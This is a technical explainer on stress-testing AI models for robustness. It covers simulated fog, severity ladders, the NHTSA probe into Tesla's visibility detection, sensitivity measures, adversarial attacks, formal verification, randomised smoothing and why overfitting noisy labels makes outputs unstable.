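### Where the varied conditions come from

Testers can record real conditions, alter existing images or simulate whole scenes. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026) call field data the "gold standard" but note that it is expensive to collect for every condition that matters. The two engineers work at the software company Kitware and complement field data with its package NRTK, which applies controlled distortions to images. They see NRTK as a way to find where a model is most fragile and where developers should therefore focus.

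Field recordings capture everything that comes with real fog, including droplets on the lens, glowing headlights and people in hoods. But nobody can record the same street at the same moment with and without fog, so a foggy set and a clear set will also differ in other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the fog. The ISO/IEC draft allows comparisons between two separate datasets if the condition of interest is the main difference between them. It distinguishes these from minimal pairs, in which two examples differ only in that condition.

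Synthetic distortion is an easy way to produce pairs of images that differ only in the condition being tested. A standard formula for fog in daylight calculates the brightness of each pixel as J·t + A·(1 − t), where J is its brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of light from the object that gets through. The value of t falls with distance d as e^(−βd), where β describes how dense the fog is, so the software needs the distance to everything in the picture. A simpler filter that spreads the same grey over the whole image makes a pedestrian at 5 metres as faint as one at 50, and a detector's results on such images may not reflect its performance in real fog. The standard formula assumes uniform fog and even daylight, so it is unsuitable for simulating headlights in fog at night.

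A simulator gives the most control. Testers can vary the fog or the pedestrian's route just as Embacher and colleagues varied the cameras. Building the scenes takes a lot of work at first, but each additional test takes little. Everything in the image is artificial, however, so a detector might fail because of how the simulator draws skin or asphalt. Testers can check for this by comparing the detector's performance on simulated and real images of clear weather before they add any fog.

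Labels complicate the comparison between real and synthetic fog. Adel and colleagues recommend checking whether a dataset is the right one to use and whether its contents are correct. In real fog, annotators may not see a distant pedestrian, so they draw no box and the detector isn't penalized for missing her. In synthetic fog, the boxes come from the original clear image and include people who can't be seen in the foggy version. The same detector could therefore have a higher miss rate in synthetic fog, even if the fog is a perfect imitation.

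A synthetic test seems to be informative about the effect it reproduces and much less so about others. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) compared image classifiers on artificially blurred pictures and on photographs that were blurry when taken. The training methods that helped with artificial blur also helped with real blur. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) compared 204 models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. These findings are compatible because the natural changes in the larger study were mostly things like new photographs of the same kinds of object or frames from videos, which artificial noise and blur do not imitate. Neither study establishes whether synthetic fog predicts performance in real fog on streets,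 so a developer who relies on it should at least check a modest number of real foggy images to see whether the detectors rank in the same order and lose about as much performance.

### Severity ladders and ImageNet-C

"Fog" can mean anything from a light haze to fog so thick that drivers can't see the end of the bonnet, so a single result for fog is hard to interpret. Testers can use a severity ladder, which divides a condition into steps of increasing strength, and measure performance at each step. RichardWebster and Veenhuis do this with parameter sweeps, in which software raises one setting step by step on the same original images.

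The steps are most useful in physical units. Meteorologists express fog as visibility, roughly the distance at which contrast drops to 5% of its original value. In the formula above, β is about 3 divided by the visibility. The next table uses this to show the contrast remaining for a pedestrian 50 metres away. Its miss rates are invented.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 50 m | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
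| Clear air | about 100% | 8% |
| 600 m | 78% | 8% |
| 300 m | 61% | 9% |
| 150 m | 37% | 12% |
| 75 m | 14% | 27% |
| 50 m | 5% | 68% |

With a baseline of 8%, the permitted rise of 5 percentage points sets the limit at 13%. The detector meets this limit at 150 metres and clearly fails at 75, so the breakdown point lies in between, and the testers should test more visibility levels in that range. The manufacturer can use the result directly to define the operating domain. It could, for example, restrict the system to visibility above 150 metres and have it hand over control below that.

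An average over the levels would be much less informative, because it depends on which levels the testers choose. The average miss rate for the five foggy levels is about 25%. If the testers replaced the 50-metre level with one at 1,000 metres that had a miss rate of 8%, the average would fall to about 13% without any change to the detector. *Statement 28* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI in its agencies requires simulated edge cases and tests under extreme conditions, but it doesn't define how extreme they must be. An agency can justify where it stops if it makes the conditions steadily harsher until they pass the point where the system breaks down.

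The best-known severity ladder in computer vision is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and applied 15 distortions at five severities each. The distortions include random noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog and heavy image compression. For a distortion c, the corruption error of a model f is

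CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + … + E(5,c)] for f ÷ the same sum for AlexNet,

where E(s,c) is the share of images that the model gets wrong at severity s. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, serves as the yardstick because some distortions are harder than others. The mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over the 15 distortions, written as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition and lower is better.

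ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the time, scored about 77, but this alone does not show a gain in robustness because ResNet-50 was also much better on undistorted images, with an error of about 24% against AlexNet's 43%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculated a second version of the score that first subtracts each model's error on clean images. On that measure ResNet-50 scored about 105, which means that distortion added slightly more to its error than to AlexNet's, even though ResNet-50 still made fewer errors on distorted images. Both figures are worth reporting, since a model's error may rise only slightly under distortion because it was already high on clean images.

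ImageNet-C is now mainly of historical interest for driving. It contains photographs of single objects, and its score averages over severity levels, so it can't show the level at which a model starts to fail. None of its 15 distortions imitates rain or night, so a model could score very well and still fail to detect people at night.

### Conditions that nobody listed

Any list of test conditions has gaps. Testers who remember rain, fog and snow may forget smoke from a field, low sun on a wet road or an insect on the lens. Testing a chosen list of conditions therefore can't show that a system is robust on open streets "under any circumstances", however careful the statistics are. Developers can instead limit the claim to the conditions they tested and watch for others while the system is in use.

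The ISO/IEC draft requires this kind of monitoring. The organisation must regularly collect data that represents actual use and apply the same thresholds as in the original tests, and do so more often where the risks are higher. Since someone has to label the data before calculating a miss rate, the method finds problems only after a delay. It is good at detecting slow changes, such as an ageing camera or a fleet's move to a rainier city, but it is too slow to help a driver who suddenly enters a smoke cloud.

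The system needs to recognise unfamiliar inputs as they arrive, a task known as out-of-distribution detection. Typically, a monitor calculates how much an image differs from the training images and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a set value. Unfamiliarity only roughly predicts failure, though. An object detector may correctly handle an image of a brightly painted bus even if its training images included none, and it may miss a person in an image that looks ordinary.

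False alarms are also a problem. Suppose dense fog makes up 0.5% of driving time, and a monitor raises the alarm in 95% of foggy moments and 2% of clear ones. In every 10,000 moments, it will raise about 48 correct alarms and 199 false ones. Because four out of five alarms are false, drivers may learn to ignore them. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor slower to detect real fog.

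A US investigation of Tesla concerns software meant to detect when a car's cameras cannot see well enough. Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, when it published its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to move away from combining them with radar in mid-2021 and added the detection software at that time. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or it warned the driver only immediately before impact.

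Tesla began developing an update to the software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall.

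In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA then asked Tesla for what amounts to a test by condition. Tesla must state the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object, and the greatest distance at which it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in strength, Tesla must give the visibility or fog density for each figure. It must also list the conditions that the system can't recognise, and count the examples of fog, glare and dust in the training, validation and test data for two versions of the monitoring software. Those counts would help show whether the monitor failed on conditions that were rare in its training data or on common ones.

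The letter defines reduced visibility as a condition the vehicle can't clear itself, and notes that wipers may handle ordinary rain and headlights may handle darkness. That definition is reasonable for investigating these crashes, but a general test would need to cover more conditions, because other detectors perform much worse at night.

Nine crashes are enough to establish that a failure happens, but calculating a crash rate in fog would also require knowing how many miles the cars drove in fog without crashing. NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, which does not separate clear days from foggy ones. Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the agency moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those on the details of each crash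 and on Tesla's own tests. The questions about detection distances and training data kept the August date. The investigation still appears to be open.

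## Measuring how strongly outputs respond to small input changes

Fog, darkness and a new camera change an image so much that some loss of performance is understandable. But when a change is too small to affect the correct answer, a good system's output should hardly change. To test this, we have to measure how much the output changes relative to the change in the input, and decide which of the many possible small changes to try.

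### Sensitivity and the Lipschitz constant

Sensitivity is the change in the output divided by the change in the input:

sensitivity = |f(x′) − f(x)| ÷ d(x, x′),

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs. Suppose the brightness of a street image falls by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the detector's confidence in a pedestrian drops from 0.9 to 0.7. The sensitivity is 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4. For the insulin pump discussed earlier, the correct dose rises by one unit for every 50 milligrams per decilitre of glucose, so the right sensitivity is 0.02. A pump that adds five units over the same range has a sensitivity of 0.1, and one that never changes the dose has a sensitivity of 0.

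The international standard on proving robustness, Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), also defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. The note beneath the definition is best ignored because it contradicts the definition, describing a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its outputs when input changes are informative. The 2022 draft had the opposite wording.

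Sensitivity varies from place to place. A detector's score may be nearly flat while a pedestrian stands in full view and fall steeply as she steps behind a van. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio that the function shows anywhere in its domain, so that

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of inputs.

The most extreme pair of inputs determines L, so testing pairs can only give a lower bound on it. An upper bound requires analysing the function itself.

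The Lipschitz constant, L, is useful for scores but not for final decisions. A useful detector has to switch from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian" somewhere, and two images on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together, so the ratio of output change to input change has no upper limit. For decisions, testers use the flip rate, the share of altered inputs that get a different decision from the original. L is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten makes L ten times larger without changing any decision.

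### What counts as a small change

Each of these measures depends on the choice of distance. Two distances are common for images, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single value. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The table uses both for a street image of 768 by 768 pixels.

| Change | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
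|---|---|---|
| Every colour value moves by one step out of 255 | 0.004 | 5.2 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1 | 1.7 |
| A pedestrian 40 pixels high and 15 wide, who differs from the background by 0.1, disappears | 0.1 | 4.2 |

Only the last change alters the correct answer, yet neither distance ranks it as the largest.

This problem affects real benchmarks. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, and lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some altered images no longer fit their original labels. A model that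 kept the original answer on those images would be wrong.

Words have no natural numerical distance between them. If a test measures a change by counting the words altered, deleting "not" counts the same as replacing "big" with "large". Categories in a table, such as marital status, also lack a natural distance. Whoever designs the test has to argue that the changes it permits don't alter the correct answer, because no formula can establish this.

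### Random perturbation

In the simplest test, testers run the system on many randomly altered copies of each input and count how often the output changes. The resulting rate estimates how often that kind of alteration changes the output, and is subject to sampling error. If the system chooses outputs partly at random, testers first need to measure how often its output changes when the input stays the same.

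AESIA's test of a classifier for false complaints, which replaces 5% of the words with random ones, is of this kind. The guide applies the test first during verification and then during validation, but it does not specify how many altered copies to test or what flip rate is acceptable. It would make sense to report flips in each direction separately. Suppose (these figures are invented) that 6% of the altered true complaints flip to "false" and 2% of the altered false ones flip to "true". The average of 4% would not show that the more harmful error is three times as common. The test also covers only a tiny fraction of the possible changes. In a 200-word complaint, there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose which ten words to replace, even before counting the possible replacements.

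Tables of figures allow a more careful version. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, describe a method developed at the bank Wells Fargo. For each row i of the data, they make K altered copies, changing variable j in copy k by

Δx = ε · b · σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of that variable, b is a budget that sets the size of the changes, and ε is a random number from a normal distribution. If customers' bills have a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars, a budget of 5% typically moves a bill by about 50 dollars. The random numbers for different variables share the correlations of the original data, so that two bills which usually rise together also rise together in the copies. With ŷᵢ as the prediction for the original row and ŷᵢₖ as the prediction for copy k, the volatility of row i is

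rPPVᵢ = √[ (1/K) · Σₖ (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)² ],

and the average of this over all rows, ArPPV, summarises the model.

A variant makes smaller changes where the data are dense and larger ones where they are sparse. For categorical variables, the method treats two values as close if their average outcomes are similar, and it produces only combinations that occur in the training data.

The researchers compared three models that predict whether credit card customers in Taiwan will default. In the table, AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The gap is the difference in AUC between the training and test data.

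| Model | AUC on test data | Gap in AUC | ArPPV, numerical variables, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | 0.745 | 0.008 | 0.422 |
| Neural network | 0.765 | 0.027 | 0.499 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.778 | 0.035 | 0.521 |

Here the model with the largest gap was also the most volatile. But when the researchers altered sex, education and marital status as well, the neural network, which relied on those variables more than the other models did, became the most volatile of the three. A ranking by sensitivity therefore depends on which changes are tested. The researchers preferred the boosted trees overall because the trees predicted best and were not much more volatile than the linear model.

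High volatility in one region can be correct, because the true risk may rise sharply there, for instance once a customer starts missing payments. Prakash R and colleagues suggest varying one variable at a time and counting how often the prediction switches between rising and falling. A steep but steady rise may reflect a real change in risk, but a prediction that rises and falls several times within a narrow range of the variable is harder to justify.

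### Metamorphic tests

The tests above only check that two outputs agree, without using the correct answer for the altered input. Metamorphic testing extends this idea to any relation that should hold between the outputs for related inputs. If we mirror a street image, the pedestrian boxes should appear in mirrored positions. If a patient's glucose reading rises and nothing else changes, the insulin dose should not fall. Neither check requires anyone to draw a box or work out a dose, so testers can run both on unlabelled data from actual use.

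AI Singapore's *Robustness Testing of AI Systems* describes a test of a model that classifies what a person is doing from the positions of their joints. The testers used DeepHunter, a program that generates altered inputs, keeps those that cause errors or unfamiliar activity inside the network, and alters them further. The only alteration was a left-right mirror image. In 5,000 rounds, the program found 2,193 defects. After the developers retrained the model on additional altered data, the same procedure found 94. Accuracy on the ordinary test set barely changed, from 65.3% to 64.3%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement.

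The program is designed to return to inputs that have already caused errors, so those counts are not flip rates, and 2,193 defects in 5,000 rounds does not mean that the model fails on 44% of mirrored poses. The retrained model may also have learned only to handle mirroring, and AI Singapore recommends testing with other alterations too.

Metamorphic tests miss errors that a model makes consistently. For example, a detector passes if it overlooks a child in both an image and its mirror image. The expected relation between the two outputs also has to be right for the task. Mirroring an image should not change the answer to whether someone is waving, but it does change the answer to whether they are waving with their left hand.

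### Adversarial search

Random changes to an input rarely produce the worst case, because their effects mostly cancel out. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of these values, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and each value may move by 8/255. If the direction of each move is random, the score typically changes by about 0.017. If an attacker picks each direction to lower the score, it falls by 0.96, about 55 times as much. This factor is the square root of the number of values, so for a street image with 1.8 million values it would be about 1,330. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like a weighted sum when the input changes are small.

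An attacker can find the harmful directions with the same calculus that developers use for training. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. In projected gradient descent, the standard method, the attacker

1. starts from a random point within the permitted range,
2. works out for each colour value whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss,
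3. moves every value a little in the direction that raises it,
4. cuts back any value that has left the permitted range, and
5. repeats steps 2 to 4, often a hundred times, and then starts again from another random point.

The usual summary measure is robust accuracy, which Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, define as the share of test inputs for which the classifier gives the correct class at every point within distance ε. A successful attack proves that an input is not robust, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy.

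RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, an ordinary network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% under attack. The leading model, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack. Its accuracy under attack is far above the 44.04% of a well-known model from 2018, but no model has overtaken it since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it in first place in June 2026. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

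All these models get their robustness from adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly, or from additions to it. This usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where it had a figure for an ordinary model with exactly the same network design, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The leading CIFAR-10 model is only about one point less accurate than the ordinary network on the leaderboard, but that network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images, so the gap probably understates the loss. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%.

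The leaderboard also shows that attack results are provisional, because a stronger attack can lower the score of an unchanged network. One model, which Bunzel describes as the most robust on CIFAR-10, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack, which puts it second on RobustBench. Stronger attacks also lowered another model's score from 71.28% to 64.20% and a third's from 18.50% to 7.40%.

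### Certificates and formal verification

To rule out every attack, we need an argument that covers all the points within a given distance at once. The Lipschitz constant provides the simplest one. Let m(x) be the margin, the score of the leading class minus the score of the runner-up. The decision stays the same as long as the original leader is still ahead. Suppose that m(x) = 0.6 and that the margin has a Lipschitz constant of 3. For any altered input x′,

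m(x′) ≥ 0.6 − 3 · d(x, x′),

which is positive whenever d(x, x′) is less than 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2. No change smaller than 0.2 can flip the decision. This is a certificate, and it holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

It is also cautious, because the real safe distance could be several times larger if the score is much flatter around x than at its steepest point elsewhere. The main difficulty is finding a tight upper limit for L. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid limit, but for ten layers with a constant of 2 each, that limit is 1,024 and the certified distance shrinks to 0.0006. Some developers therefore build networks in which no layer can have a constant above 1. In the version that Prach and Lampert use, the whole list of class scores has a constant of 1. The difference between two scores can change √2 times as fast, so a certificate for ε = 36/255 in ℓ2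 distance requires a margin of about 0.2. The check takes no longer than running the network once.

In formal verification, as the ISO/IEC standard describes it, the analyst writes a particular network as a mathematical function, states the requirement exactly (for example, that no change of up to 2/255 per value alters the label), and runs a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. According to the standard, statistics can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but proving it requires formal analysis.

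A verifier can give an inconclusive result when it ignores how values in the network are related. Suppose one part of a network copies the input x into a, another copies it into b, and the margin is a − b + 0.1. The margin is always 0.1, so the decision never flips. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a verifier that only tracks ranges calculates that a and b each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the margin lies between −0.1 and 0.3. It can't rule out a negative margin because it doesn't track that a and b are equal. If it splits the range of x into four parts, each 0.05 wide, it calculates a margin between 0.05 and 0.15 in every part, which proves that the decision doesn't flip.

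Such divisions multiply quickly. Halving the range of every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image creates 2³⁰⁷² parts. According to AESIA, tracking simple ranges can handle millions of neurons per second but is imprecise, while some of the more precise methods don't scale to large networks. The most successful programs split the problem only where necessary and track linear formulas, which would preserve the link between a and b.

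### How large a network can be verified

The best evidence comes from an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

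The size of network that can be verified depends on its design and on how much of the input may change. One set of tasks uses VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. These tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 colour values, so a proof for this network may cover changes to only one pixel. Other designs have to be far smaller. The competition's vision transformers, a design common in current image models, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. An object detector in the competition takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, less than a two-hundredth of the size of the street images discussed here, and the proof only has to show that at least one box still identifies the same object.

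Proofs can be much broader when a network has only a few meaningful inputs. In one set of aircraft collision avoidance tasks, the networks have 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. A property of these networks can cover whole ranges of flight conditions instead of only the inputs close to one example.

Verification time is a serious limit even for small image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 2/255, the standard network was provably right on 66.0% of images, and the verifier ran out of time on 6.6%. A wider version was provably right on 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second, so we can't tell which is more robust.

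The next table compares attack results and proofs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A dash marks a figure that neither RobustBench nor the competition report gives.

| Network | Right on unaltered images | Right under attack | Provably right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0% |
| RobustBench leader | 93.68% | 73.71% | — |
| Verifiable network, 2026 competition | 57.19% | — | 35.49% |
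| Verifiable network, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

For the 2020 network, which has both figures, the robustness measured by attacks and the robustness established by proof differ by only 0.4 points, so the middle rows don't show that attacks overstate robustness by a factor of two. The proven figures are lower mainly because the networks that permit proofs are much less accurate to begin with. For the leading network, 73.71% is still only an upper limit on robustness, and there is no useful lower limit.

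Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The competition recorded 955 wrong or unsupported results for one unfinished tool, 94 for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. A smaller problem is that many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Most of the proofs also concern changes that no camera would produce. Ladner and colleagues note that researchers have studied bounded changes to pixels more than real-world shifts. One set of tasks involves a moving camera, but it moves only around a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas Embacher and colleagues compared two camera positions that differed in height by 50 centimetres.

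### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large to analyse, randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that holds with high probability. It replaces the original classifier f with a new one, which adds random noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every colour value. If the two most likely classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under this noise, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 distance below

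R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula works because a small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and most of the shifted cloud overlaps with the original one. The probabilities of the classes therefore can't change abruptly, even if f does.

Prach and Lampert use σ = 1/8. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.16, which covers their standard distance of 36/255 (about 0.14). With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2, the radius is about 0.11, which is too small.

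We don't know p₁ and p₂ exactly, so a certificate has to use cautious estimates from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, we can be 95% confident that p₁ is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of about 0.34. With 10,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 0.43. Running a network thousands of times for each image is impractical for a car that has to react within a fraction of a second. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may be as fragile as before.

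A radius of 0.16 is small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each colour value by less than one step out of 255, whereas the leaderboard allows attackers to change each by up to eight.

### Average case or worst case

Researchers disagree about whether to judge a system by its typical response to small changes or by its worst one. One argument for using the typical response is that sensor noise has no tendency to line up with the directions that hurt a detector most. In the simple sum above, a random change had less than a fiftieth of the effect of an attack. Another argument is that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. If nobody is attacking a system, eight points of accuracy on everyday images is a lot to lose for protection against changes that will practically never occur.

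The argument for testing the worst case is strongest where someone gains from an error. People who file false complaints, for example, want the classifier to label their complaints as true, and they can learn which phrases work. The police would learn very little about that risk from random word swaps, so they should search for the most damaging wording as well. The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to resist such attempts.

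Rare failures also matter at scale. A camera that records 30 frames per second takes a million frames in about nine hours of driving, so a flip rate of one in a million would still produce about one flip in that time. Showing that the rate is lower would take about three million independent samples without a flip. A single missed frame may do no harm if the detector finds the pedestrian again in the next one, but a fault that persists across frames is more likely to cause harm.

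Prakash R and colleagues mention a compromise: reporting the largest change among the random copies instead of the average. This better shows how much an unlucky random change can affect the output, but it can't replace an attack. In the simple sum, the largest change among 100 random copies would be about 0.05, while an attacker could still cause a change of 0.96.

Success on one kind of test does not ensure success on the other. The calculation for the simple sum shows how a model can pass any practical number of random tests and still fail under attack. A certified model could also do badly with an ordinary cheap camera, because its guarantee covers only changes within a set distance, and natural noise is often larger. Noise with a standard deviation of 2% of the brightness range looks mild, yet in a CIFAR-10 image its ℓ2 size is about 1.1, nearly eight times the 0.14 that Prach and Lampert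 certify. Its largest single change is typically around 18 steps out of 255, which also exceeds the leaderboard's limit of eight.

For a pedestrian detector, it makes sense to measure the flip rate under noise recorded from the actual camera first, then run an adversarial search to find how bad the rare cases can be. The insulin pump has only a few inputs, so a proof over the whole range of plausible readings may be feasible, and relying on averages would then be hard to justify.

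## Why fitting the training data too closely makes outputs jump

A test can show that a model's output jumps when the input barely moves, but not why. One explanation is overfitting. When some training labels are wrong, the model reproduces them anyway, which requires its output to change sharply between neighbouring inputs. A mathematical proof shows that this happens in models with only a few inputs. The case is weaker for image classifiers, mainly because two images are rarely close together.

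### Why a close fit can force a steep slope

Suppose a model predicts a number from a single input, and the correct output rises by one unit for every unit of input. Two training inputs, 1.00 and 1.01, have correct outputs of 2.20 and 2.21, but measurement errors make their labels 2.0 and 2.5. If the model reproduces both labels, its output must rise by 0.5 over a distance of 0.01, an average slope of 50 instead of the true slope of 1. If the input drifts by 0.002 between these points, the output changes by about 0.1 instead of 0.002.

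No choice of model avoids this. Any function that passes through both points has a Lipschitz constant of at least 50. The argument has three premises:

1. The labels contain noise.
2. The model interpolates, meaning that it fits the labels exactly or almost exactly.
3. Some training inputs lie close together but have different labels.

The slope between the two points is steep because the labels contain measurement errors, the model fits those labels closely, and the inputs are close together. With correct labels, the slope would be 1. A model that averaged neighbouring labels would give about 2.25 at both points, so its output would barely change between them. If the inputs were a whole unit apart, the same measurement errors would add only about 0.5 to the slope.

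When a model has only one input variable, more data makes the problem worse. If n training points are spread over an interval of length 1, the average gap between neighbours is 1/n, but the label noise stays the same size. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 typically makes two labels differ by about 0.28, so an interpolating model needs slopes of around 28 with 100 points and around 2,800 with 10,000.

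### Why good average predictions don't help

An interpolating model can still predict well on average, which is called benign overfitting. Suppose 100 training points are evenly spaced on an interval of length 1. A model gives the correct output everywhere except in a spike 0.0001 wide around each training point, where it jumps to match the label. The spikes cover only 1% of the interval, so they would hardly affect the error on a held-out test. But if an attacker can move the input by 0.005, every input is within reach of a spike. Making the spikes narrower reduces the average error further but gives no protection against the attacker.

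Classifiers can fail in the same way. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) prove that if the data form a modest number of tight clusters, each belonging to a single class, a small amount of label noise can make every cluster vulnerable to attack. Take 100 equally common clusters and 100,000 training examples, 1% of them with a wrong label. The chance that a given cluster contains no wrong label is about (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 0.005%, so every cluster almost certainly contains at least one. If the model reproduces all its training labels, an attacker who can move an input anywhere within its cluster can always reach a point with the wrong output. The model may still classify nearly every unaltered input correctly.

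Overfitting can be harmful even when judged by average error. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (Wen, Teng and Zhang, 2022) found that a standard image network overfitted benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) studied functions that fit noisy labels exactly while staying nearly as smooth as possible. It proves that, for a fixed number of input variables and a certain range of smoothness, the average error of these functions stays above a positive constant however much data there is. The error persists because a smooth function can't return to the correct output quickly enough after fitting a wrong label.

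With few inputs, the interpolating models that predict well tend to be the spiky ones, which are the easiest to attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) analysed one such spiky method and proved that its error under attack becomes infinite after a finite training time, even though its average error goes to zero as the data grow. They also studied very wide neural networks, whose training can be approximated by a simpler method. These networks achieve the best possible rate of improvement under attack if training stops early enough, but they become vulnerable if it continues until they fit the training data exactly.

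### What interpolation costs under attack

The most general result comes from Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*. They measure performance by the adversarial risk, the average of

max (f(x′) − T(x))² over all x′ within distance r of x,

where T(x) is the correct output for the original input. They then ask how low the worst-case adversarial risk can be for any method that comes within δ of every training label. With n training points, d inputs and a correct function of smoothness β, the answer, up to constant factors, is

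r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)) + the average over x of E[max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊²],

where ξᵢ is the noise in label i, the maximum covers the training points within r of x, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero.

The power of r reflects how much the correct output can itself change within distance r, and the power of n is the usual error from having limited data. Both terms apply to every method. The remaining term, which applies only to interpolating methods, is the size of the worst label error within the attacker's reach, minus any error the model is allowed to leave unfitted. An interpolating model has copied that label error, so the attacker only has to move the input to the point where it occurs.

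This extra term depends mostly on nr^d, which is roughly the number of training points within distance r of the input. When the fit is close (δ is at most a fixed multiple of the noise), the term behaves as follows.

| Training points within reach (nr^d) | Extra term |
|---|---|
| Far below 1 | Proportional to nr^d |
| About 1 or more | Does not shrink to zero, however large n is |
| More than a fixed multiple of log n | Grows like log(nr^d), without limit |

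In the last case, a model that always outputs zero would eventually do better. A looser fit avoids the damage only if the tolerance δ is about as large as the biggest label errors in the dataset, and a model allowed to miss its training labels by that much is hardly interpolating.

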